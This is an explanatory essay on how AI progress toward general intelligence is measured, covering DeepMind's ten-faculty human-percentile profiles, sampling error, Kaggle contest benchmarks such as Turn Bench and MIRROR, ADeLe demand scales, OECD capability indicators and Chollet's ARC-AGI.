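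Few existing tests meet these conditions. Many good benchmarks are public, and Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google had opened a public contest to build tests for those four abilities and for executive functions.

People then take the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge gained through schooling. The education requirement probably raises the sample's median score somewhat, especially on tasks that depend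 on knowledge.

Anyone who writes new, private tasks also has to recruit new people to take them, because the published norms of an existing human test apply only to that test. Using an existing test would be cheaper. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) compared leading models with the published norms of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and found that most models reached at least the 99.5th percentile for working memory.

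In the last stage, the evaluator combines each person's and each system's task results into one score per faculty, then finds where each system falls among the people. The simplest method is to aggregate the task scores directly, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory may work better. It estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, accounting for each question's difficulty.

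### From a raw score to a percentile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, work through a real example. Burnell is a co-author. On AIME 2025, an invitational American mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread, was 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. Its distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

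(13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

If human scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, this puts the model in about the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the average, or in about the bottom 16%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, above roughly two-thirds of people by the same calculation.

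These two percentiles refer to different groups. Everyone who takes the AIME has already done well in an earlier contest, so the top 3% of contestants is a far higher standard than the top 3% of adults. A profile with bars from both tests would understate the model's lead in mathematics. This is a good reason to test the same people, or at least the same kind of sample, on every task.

Assuming that scores follow a normal curve also causes a problem. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 would be only 1.57 standard deviations above the average, around the 94th percentile, so no system could reach the 99th by this method. Burnell and colleagues propose counting the people whom the system outperforms, which avoids this assumption. But counting doesn't help if the test is too easy. If a tenth of the sample gets everything right, no system can outperform more than 90% of it.

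The count also depends on who happened to be in the sample. Suppose a system outperforms 35 of 50 people on memory, which puts it at the 70th percentile. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion outperformed and n is the number of people. Here it is about 13 percentage points, and with 1,000 people it would be about 3. The formula works poorly near 0% and 100%, so the last two rows of this table use an exact method.

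| People in the sample | People outperformed | Percentile | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 35 | 70 | 57–83 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70 | 67–73 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 93–100 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 99 | 98.2–99.5 |

A sample of 50 can't establish that a system is at the 99th percentile, even if the system beats everyone in it. Small samples can also mislead when the conclusion depends on all ten faculties. If a system truly outperforms 60% of adults on every faculty, and a separate group of 50 people takes the tests for each one, the system has about a 45% chance of appearing to fall below the median on at least one faculty. With groups of 1,000, this would almost never happen.

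Burnell and colleagues ask for a "large" sample of people but give no number. They emphasise sources of uncertainty that recruiting more people would not reduce: poor or insufficiently varied tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same question.

### Three ways to read a profile

Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a profile might show:

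- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** The system matches at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample at anything in the taxonomy, though even a very good sample won't include the full extent of human ability.

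Most people would fail to reach the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, with normally distributed scores, only about one person in 11 would manage it. The other ten would have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the same reading, though most of them presumably hold down jobs. Since it is normal for a person to be below the median on at least one faculty, the size of a system's shortfall matters much more than its existence. A system above all ten medians also couldn't necessarily replace half the people in the sample, since nearly all of them might still be better than it at something.

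Shane Legg, the framework's senior author and a DeepMind co-founder, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. After a system passed the tests, Legg would also give teams full access to it and let them search for weaknesses for months. The three-stage protocol has no such search, and adding one would help catch failures that the chosen tasks missed.

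### Does a weak faculty mean failure at real tasks?

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They argue on theoretical grounds that a system that cannot plan should struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding should struggle in complicated dealings with people. They say researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

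Whether a weakness leads to failure depends partly on whether other abilities can make up for it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case. Someone who forgets to do things at the right time can compensate with careful planning. But excellent spatial reasoning won't let a person drive a car without having learned to operate it.

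Their statistical model can represent either case. Suppose a task requires language, planning and memory, and a system exceeds the language and planning requirements by two units each but falls two units short on memory. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the model averages the three margins and gives the system about a 66% chance of success (with the model's baseline term set to zero). If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the chance is about 12%. The intermediate setting that Prunty and colleagues adopted gives about 28%. They chose it because it recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated systems well, and they leave to future work the question of whether real tasks behave this way.

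A weakness may also disappear once a company deploys the model. Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that tracks objects in the background can supply object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A weakness that would stop a person from doing a job may also not stop an AI system, because the system may do the job differently. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised skills, whereas AI systems often succeed at coding through statistical pattern matching.

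The hypothesis is still likely to be true as worded, because it requires failure at only "some" tasks, and for almost any faculty there is a task that depends on little else. A system with very poor vision will fail to describe what is in a photograph, however well it reasons. But the hypothesis is hard to refute and not very informative, since it doesn't specify which tasks a system will fail or how many. A more useful test would compare systems with similar overall scores but different weak faculties, and check whether each one fails mainly at the jobs that depend on its weakness. Until someone does this, a low score is a good reason to test a system on the job in question, which Burnell and colleagues consider essential anyway.

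### Has DeepMind published any real profiles?

The three profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems, and the human scores in them are also illustrative. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system. The closest example, a chart from Morris and colleagues in January, used real results only for the mathematics and visual reasoning bars, and the other three bars were invented.

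*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes DeepMind's most recent large benchmark, which uses 544 prompts to test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. This is relevant to the randomness that Burnell and colleagues worry about, but it doesn't show where models rank among people on each faculty.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), by other researchers, makes a partial comparison with a similar group of people, all with at least a secondary education. It covers abilities such as metacognition, self-awareness and social awareness. The best models matched or exceeded people on many of these abilities but were behind on metacognition and self-awareness. The average range of scores was 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. If individual people's scores are also this close together, a model only a few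 points below the human average could be near the bottom of a percentile scale.

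## How is a named ability turned into a test?

DeepMind launched a contest to fill the largest gaps in the available tests. It ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026, on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, and had five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to Burnell and colleagues, the contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

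An entrant had to decide what a model would do and how a program would mark the result. Kang and Aaron, who work on benchmarks at Kaggle, demonstrate the procedure in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026) with the riddle "What gets wetter as it dries?" One line of code checks whether the answer contains "towel". A test author groups such checks into a task, runs it on a set of models, and combines several tasks into a benchmark.

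It is easy to label a riddle a reasoning test and pass any reply that contains the word "towel", but nothing in this procedure connects the score to an ability. The riddle is old, so a model has probably memorized the answer, and the reply "definitely not a towel" would also pass. A test of reasoning would have to rule out both.

### Learning and attention

A test of learning has to measure what a model gains from experience during the test. Prior knowledge spoils this measurement, and language models start with a great deal of it. One remedy is to make up the thing to be learned. In ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle set from 2019, the test-taker sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every puzzle is unique, so memorising old ones doesn't help. The latest version uses small video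 games instead of grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) adds that some games are hidden so that no one can memorise them.

These puzzles were not written for the contest, and they may not belong under learning. ARC-AGI-1 tests fluid intelligence, which DeepMind's framework puts under problem solving. Someone who solves a puzzle at first sight may have reasoned well without learning much. To isolate learning, a tester could compare a model's results on the first and tenth levels of a new game and use the improvement as the learning score. The tester would change the order of the levels between runs so that the later ones aren't simply easier. A model that played almost perfectly from the start would get a low score simply because it had little room to improve.

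Comparing scores can also test attention. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly, but only 80% after the tester adds irrelevant details, such as the prices of things nobody buys. The arithmetic hasn't changed, so the model's reasoning probably didn't cause the drop. But the problems are now longer, and some models do worse on long inputs regardless of content. The tester could separate the effects of length and distraction with a third version, which adds the same amount of easily ignored filler. If the model scored 93% on that version, length would account for two of the 15 lost points and distraction for the other 13.

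The added details must also be clearly irrelevant. If one of them is a discount that might apply to the purchase, an answer marked wrong may just reflect a different reading of the question. This task covers only one part of attention. Burnell and colleagues also include noticing a sudden change, which would need a different test.

### Turn Bench: a game whose goal changes

Executive functions are harder to isolate because the track covers several abilities, from planning to switching between strategies. A model could also fail a test because the rules are complicated, the arithmetic is difficult or the task requires specialist knowledge. Turn Bench, which won a track prize for executive functions, uses simple games to avoid these problems. One of its two creators describes the work in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*.

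The author wanted games that take little skill and have one clear winning strategy, which a player would find only by using the ability being tested. Ideally, the losing strategy would also point to a lack of that ability. The author compares these games to chess puzzles, which can show mastery of a particular tactic, whereas winning whole games of chess shows general strategic strength.

In the Farm Games, the player either gathers resources by hand each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In an example with invented numbers, gathering yields 4 gold a day, while a farm takes six days to build and then yields 12 a day. A player who needs 70 gold in 12 days must build, because the farm will produce 72 and gathering only 48. After three days of building, the goal changes to 16 gold by the end of day seven. The farm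 would now produce only 12 in time, but gathering on the four remaining days would yield exactly 16, so the player has to abandon the half-built farm.

Some models reasoned badly at the start and could no longer win after that. Better ones noticed that the goal had changed but didn't switch to the right strategy. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building. Haiku clearly failed to change course, which is different from misunderstanding the game at the start. A model's win rate combines both kinds of failure. Counting only the games in which the model was on course to win when the goal changed would give a purer measure of switching.

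The Battle Games are simplified Pokémon battles. Each side has three creatures, and some types are strong against others, but the player has to find out which by trying them. In some variants these strengths change, and in others the opponent changes its pattern of actions. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn. It then tried its other creatures again to confirm they were worse, and committed to the best one only around turn 13. At that point the game reversed the strengths, and the model stuck with what had become a bad choice.

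The author attributes this to poor working memory and a lack of flexibility. The lack of flexibility seems right, but the memory explanation is less convincing because the prompt grew with every turn, so the early results were probably still in it. The model may instead have sought more confirmation than it needed. The author noticed that long written reasoning sometimes hurt models in these games by leading them to second-guess themselves.

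Running the games was expensive because there were eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game could last more than 20 turns, with paragraphs of reasoning at every turn. To save money, the program ended a game once the model could no longer win. It also awarded a win in the Farm Games as soon as the model switched correctly. Models that switched correctly nearly always went on to win, so this probably changed few scores, but the Farm Games no longer test whether a model carries out its new plan.

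All five people who tried the games found them trivial. Even if they had been a random sample, this would be compatible with anywhere from 48% to 100% of people finding the games trivial. The result is enough to show that the rules make sense to people, but not to place a model on DeepMind's percentile scale.

A more basic concern for the author is that a score depends partly on the prompt, since a model might perform below its ability and a different prompt might bring out better play. Decades of research link people's scores on cognitive tests to their success at work, but there is little comparable evidence for language models. The author thinks a good evaluation should either closely resemble the real job or give stable results when the prompt and context vary, and admits that Turn Bench does neither. Stability would be fairly easy to check by changing the setting from a farm to a workshop,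 rewording the instructions and seeing whether the models keep the same ranking.

*Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) offers some independent support for using games. It compared models' results on standard benchmarks, interactive games and cognitive tests. Scores on tests of executive function and social skills correlated more strongly with game results than with benchmark results, and differences between models were clearer in the games. Games may therefore measure something that question sets miss, but the study does not show that success in a game carries over to a job.

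### A planning test closer to a real job

Another entry in the executive functions track had models schedule employees' shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) explains that standard optimisation software can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. A program generates new problems at any size, from 105 slots to 3,360. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. These were the top four models:

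| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 have almost the same average, but GPT-5.4 is better on medium problems and Gemma 4 is better on large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is last of the four on medium problems and second on large ones. If the test measured a single planning ability, the models should keep roughly the same order at every size. The order may change because filling 3,360 slots also requires writing a very long answer without mistakes, and some models may lose points for mistakes in writing it out even when their plan is good. Asking models to copy out a finished schedule of the same length would show how much this matters.

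### Social cognition

In a well-known test of theory of mind, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. The story appears in so many textbooks that a language model can answer from memory. A good test of social cognition has to use a situation that is new to the model and in which success depends on working out what others know or want.

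A game with other players can test a named ability. Kang and Aaron describe Werewolf, which Kaggle uses to test deception. A few players secretly play werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Every conversation is different, so a model can't memorise the right moves.

In games, a model's results depend on its opponents and on luck. Kaggle's poker comparison took about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance. Results also depend on what a model is inclined to do. Aaron says some newer models play poker worse than older ones because they are more averse to risk. Similarly, a model might lose at Werewolf because its training discouraged lying, even if it understands the other players well. Burnell and colleagues want to keep ability and inclination separate, but a win rate combines them.

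### Calibration, and why a bet can reveal more than a question

Metacognition includes knowing how likely one is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, a tester groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and 60% are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points.

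Good calibration alone doesn't show much self-knowledge. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A tester therefore also needs to check that the model's confidence is higher on the questions it gets right.

*Designing Games for LLMs* proposes using betting games to measure how confident a model is, rather than simply asking it. The paper gives two reasons to doubt the model's answer. The number may just be a phrase the model learned to produce in training, and even if it is accurate, it may not affect what the model does next. The proposal borrows from economics the idea that people's purchases show what they want better than their statements do.

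Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering gains p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 2, the model should answer only if it is more than 67% sure, and with L = 4, only if it is more than 80% sure. A model that answers in the first case and abstains in the second is acting as if its confidence were between 67% and 80%, so the tester can estimate its confidence without asking it for a number.

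This calculation assumes that the model maximizes its expected score regardless of risk. The poker results suggest that some models are risk-averse. A risk-averse model would abstain more often than its confidence justified, so the tester would underestimate its confidence.

The payoffs also need to be chosen carefully. In a benchmark called MIRROR, a model bets between one and ten points on its answer, winning that many points if the answer is right and losing them if the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, a bet of w points gains w(2p − 1) on average. That is positive whenever p is above one half, so the best bet is ten points whether the model is 55% or 95% sure. The bets of a model that maximized its expected score would therefore not distinguish between these levels of confidence, which is what the tester wants to measure.

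A scoring rule avoids this if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model's true confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 90% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

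### MIRROR: knowing one's limits and acting on them

A model could be well calibrated and still go ahead with tasks it is likely to fail. GAUGE, which won one of the contest's four grand prizes, tests for this. It measures how well a model judges its own confidence, whether the model behaves differently when unsure, and whether its decisions follow from its confidence. According to Eros Innovation's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), two of the company's researchers ran GAUGE on eight models, using questions about mathematics, logic and facts. The press release contains no scores.

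*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) studied the same gap in 16 models from eight labs and reported detailed results. The only proprietary frontier model among them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the method is still worth understanding.

MIRROR consists of eight experiments, and its main set of 5,000 questions covers eight domains. Wang used five methods to measure how sure a model was of its answers. The model could bet on its answer, skip the question, choose between an easy question and a hard one, or hand the question to a tool or a person. In the fifth method, the model just answered, and Wang looked for hedging in its wording. Each method used a fresh conversation. If all five identify the same questions as difficult for a model, the result is unlikely to come from the wording of one prompt. Other experiments tested whether models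 adjust their bets after feedback, whether they notice flawed premises, and whether larger models do better.

Wang reports that every model was overconfident, citing a "MIRROR gap" that was positive for all of them. The gap can't show overconfidence because it is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely. It can never be negative, and it doesn't take the size of the bets into account.

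The paper has better evidence elsewhere. When Wang asked models to predict their success on tasks that combined two domains, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. The average Brier score was 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by predicting 50% every time.

The most important experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. For each part, a model could go ahead alone or pass the work to a tool or a person. Wang looked at the parts that fell in a model's weak domains, where its accuracy had been below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of these parts on which the model went ahead and got the answer wrong. Wang measured it under four conditions:

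| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| The model gets no information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and instructions for acting on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide | 14.3% |

Showing models their own scores made no difference. Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of their limits but don't act on it, and that only an outside constraint works. The claim that only an outside constraint works is too strong, since the instructions also produced a statistically significant improvement. The scores' lack of effect also has a more charitable explanation. A 40% score on geometry questions doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Whether the model should go ahead at 40% depends on the penalty for a mistake, as in the betting game, and a list of scores doesn't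 include that.

Much of the fall in confident failures to 14.3% follows from how they are defined. Work that goes to someone else can't count as a confident failure, so a program that handed off everything would score zero. The model would not have failed on 38.7% of the cases that Wang's program handed off. The benefit also depends on who receives the work. With a helper who was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. This rise is a better guide to the program's value than the 76% drop in confident failures that Wang emphasises.

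Twenty people also took part, and their confident failure rate was zero, compared with 38.7% for the best model. But they had scored near the maximum on the first experiment and had few weak domains, so Wang fell back on counting each person's two lowest domains as weak. People who know nearly all the answers will rarely be confidently wrong, however poorly they judge their own limits. A fair comparison would give people questions that they get wrong about as often as the models do.

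### What an open call produces

An open call attracts ideas that a single laboratory would be unlikely to have. Kang describes a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience who knew of fatal accidents at treatment plants and, outside the contest, built a benchmark to find out whether AI could help prevent them. Entrants had similar freedom, and those in the executive functions track alone built tests around imaginary farms, creature battles and staff schedules.

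The same freedom makes the results hard to compare. A model that does well at scheduling and badly at creature battles has no obvious score for executive functions, because nobody designed the two tests to fit together. Results on a single benchmark can also vary with how the tester runs it. Kang recalls that a lab objected to its model's score on a Kaggle benchmark, reran the test with a feature called compaction, which Kaggle had not switched on for any model, and got a substantially better score.

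Test quality also varies a lot. The project *agi hackathon* (2026) prepared 2,861 questions covering all five tracks. Its status page listed expected model accuracy, such as 10–25% for metacognition, while the runs on real models were still pending. These expected scores are guesses, and even a low score from a real run wouldn't show that the questions measure metacognition, because models can also score low on badly written questions.

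Entries have to be judged for quality, and Kang says that judging innovation and creativity still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes work. Judges can also see originality in a write-up more easily than evidence that a test measures the right thing. That evidence may require a second test of the same ability and many more models.

Human data is the hardest part for entrants to provide, because they had one month and DeepMind's protocol calls for a demographically representative sample of adults. Turn Bench won its prize with five testers. DeepMind could reasonably let outsiders invent the tasks and then pay for human testing of at least the winning entries.

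Google held another open call in November 2026, alongside the reliability benchmark Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that the new contest lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 for tasks that frontier models still get wrong. These submissions are much easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a model got a simple question wrong without first agreeing on which ability the question measures.

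## What other ways of dividing ability exist, and do they agree?

Entrants in DeepMind's contest took its list of faculties as given, but other researchers have divided ability differently. One group rates every test question on 18 scales, and the OECD tracks AI progress on nine. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks no list of skills amounts to intelligence.

### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

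A physics word problem requires reading, arithmetic and knowledge of physics at once, so it's hard to say which track it belongs to. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid the choice by rating every question on every scale. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and it has these scales:

| Group | Scales |
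| --- | --- |
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine and law |
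| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, volume |

Atypicality measures how unlikely the question is to have already appeared online or in a textbook. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard the answer is to guess, which brings the total to 19 numbers per question.

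Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. The Sally and Anne story, for example, might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale, with three example questions at each level, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

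The next step is to estimate what level a model can meet. For natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other scale had a higher rating, so that a failure was unlikely to come from something else. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the simplest version of the curve, a model with ability *a* facing a question with demand *d* has this chance of success:

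1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. By this formula it would get about 79% of level-3 questions right and 33% of level-5 questions. (The fitted curves also vary in steepness, so the real percentages differ somewhat.)

An ability estimated this way depends much less than accuracy does on which questions are in the test. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a percentile, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models or people took the test.

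Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models this way. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and numbers, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's now-old o1, got a fair share of the level-5 questions right. The scales have no upper limit, but measuring a 2026 model would require adding much harder questions.

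### How well does ADeLe predict?

Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, whether a given AI system would answer it correctly. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the model gave a higher chance of a correct answer to a randomly chosen question that the system got right than to one that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

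The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the predictor had never seen and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between tasks. On new benchmarks, though, the predictions got worse mainly for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Today's frontier models are also reasoning models.

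Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, and on new tasks GPT-4o's was 0.85.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help governments understand what AI can do. Seven of the nine scales cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. An OECD technical volume also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which was not included in the released set.

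Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 requires every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Reaching level 5 on all nine scales would be a possible standard for calling a system AGI. The ratings describe the state of the art across AI systems, so no single product necessarily reaches the rated level on every scale.

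The OECD rated AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. Level 3 for language includes advanced logical and social reasoning, so a system's social understanding affects its rating on more than one scale.

Experts assign the levels, using benchmarks and competitions where these exist and their own judgement where they don't. This lets the OECD cover abilities that have no good test, but an outsider can't recalculate a rating the way anyone with the data can recalculate an ADeLe score. The OECD also acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or with experts.

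The OECD's ratings date from November 2024, and it does not appear to have published the first update it planned for early 2026. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* put AI at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. It gave operating in unknown environments as an example of a level-4 ability that would keep some jobs safe from current AI. That example now looks doubtful because GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games without instructions, although a simple game is much easier to operate in than a building site.

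The OECD's coarse scales make more sense given their intended use. OECD (2026) matched the indicators to occupations and found that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. A government can use these findings to plan training programmes even if the levels are rough.

### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce the skill in other ways. A programmer can build the solution in, or train the system on so many examples that nothing in the test is new. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, since a developer can prepare a system for each of them. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into skill at things it wasn't prepared for. Without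 the weights and averages over many tasks, the definition is roughly

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 1.8. Dividing difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives the first system a score of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the second 0.8/2 = 0.4, a fivefold difference even though their final skill is the same. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them using the shortest possible computer programs, which there is no general way to find. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

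The ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical way to test the ability to handle new problems separately from skill. They require only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting, and each puzzle is new. Larger language models made little progress on the first set, even as their scores on knowledge exams rose. Puzzle scores improved once models began to reason at length before answering. These results are decent evidence that a model can become more skilled without getting better at handling new problems.

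ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize therefore counts actions as well as completed levels in ARC-AGI-3. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

When the games came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

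Astra clearly learns these games efficiently once it starts playing. It is harder to say whether it is intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the denominator of his formula includes everything a system brings to the game, which the action count leaves out. Astra's training covered far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar games, and the count wouldn't show it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

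### Where the frameworks put the same ability

The table shows where six abilities belong in each framework.

| Ability | "Definition of AGI" | DeepMind | ADeLe | OECD | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of mind | 2 points under reasoning | Branch of social cognition | One scale, with social cognition | No separate scale; closest to social interaction | Not tested |
| Working memory | Own domain, 10 points | Executive functions | No scale | No separate scale | No separate score |
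| Mathematics | Own domain, 10 points | Split between reasoning and problem solving | Quantitative reasoning and formal sciences | No separate scale | Not tested |
| Speed | Own domain, 10 points | Recorded across all faculties | No scale for the system's speed | No separate scale | Counts actions, not time |
| Planning | 1 point under reasoning | Executive functions | No separate scale | No separate scale | One of four components, without its own score |
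| Knowledge | Own domain, 10 points | Part of memory | Five scales | Shares a scale with learning and memory | Kept to a minimum on purpose |

The frameworks disagree about where each of the six belongs, and some of the differences would considerably change a system's result. A system with no theory of mind would lose 2% of its total under the "Definition of AGI", but under DeepMind's framework it could easily fall below the human median for a whole faculty, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a significant weakness.

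The disagreement is sharpest over working memory and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the total score, while Zhou and colleagues leave both out as uninformative about AI. Without those two domains, GPT-5 would score 50 points out of 80, or 62.5% instead of 57%. The disagreement may be partly due to the kind of test, since ADeLe uses only text and GPT-5 lost points for working memory only on tasks with images or sound.

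Many of the other differences come from the frameworks' different purposes. The OECD includes robotics because it wants to know about jobs, and Chollet excludes knowledge because a system can rely on it instead of learning. The treatment of planning is harder to explain this way. Planning matters for almost any long piece of work, yet it has one point in the "Definition" and no scale of its own in ADeLe.

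### Convenience or real divisions?

Several different lists of tracks may be useful if each is meant only as a practical convenience, just as one library can shelve a history of medicine under history and another under medicine without either making a mistake. But if a list is meant to describe real divisions in ability, at most one of two conflicting lists is correct.

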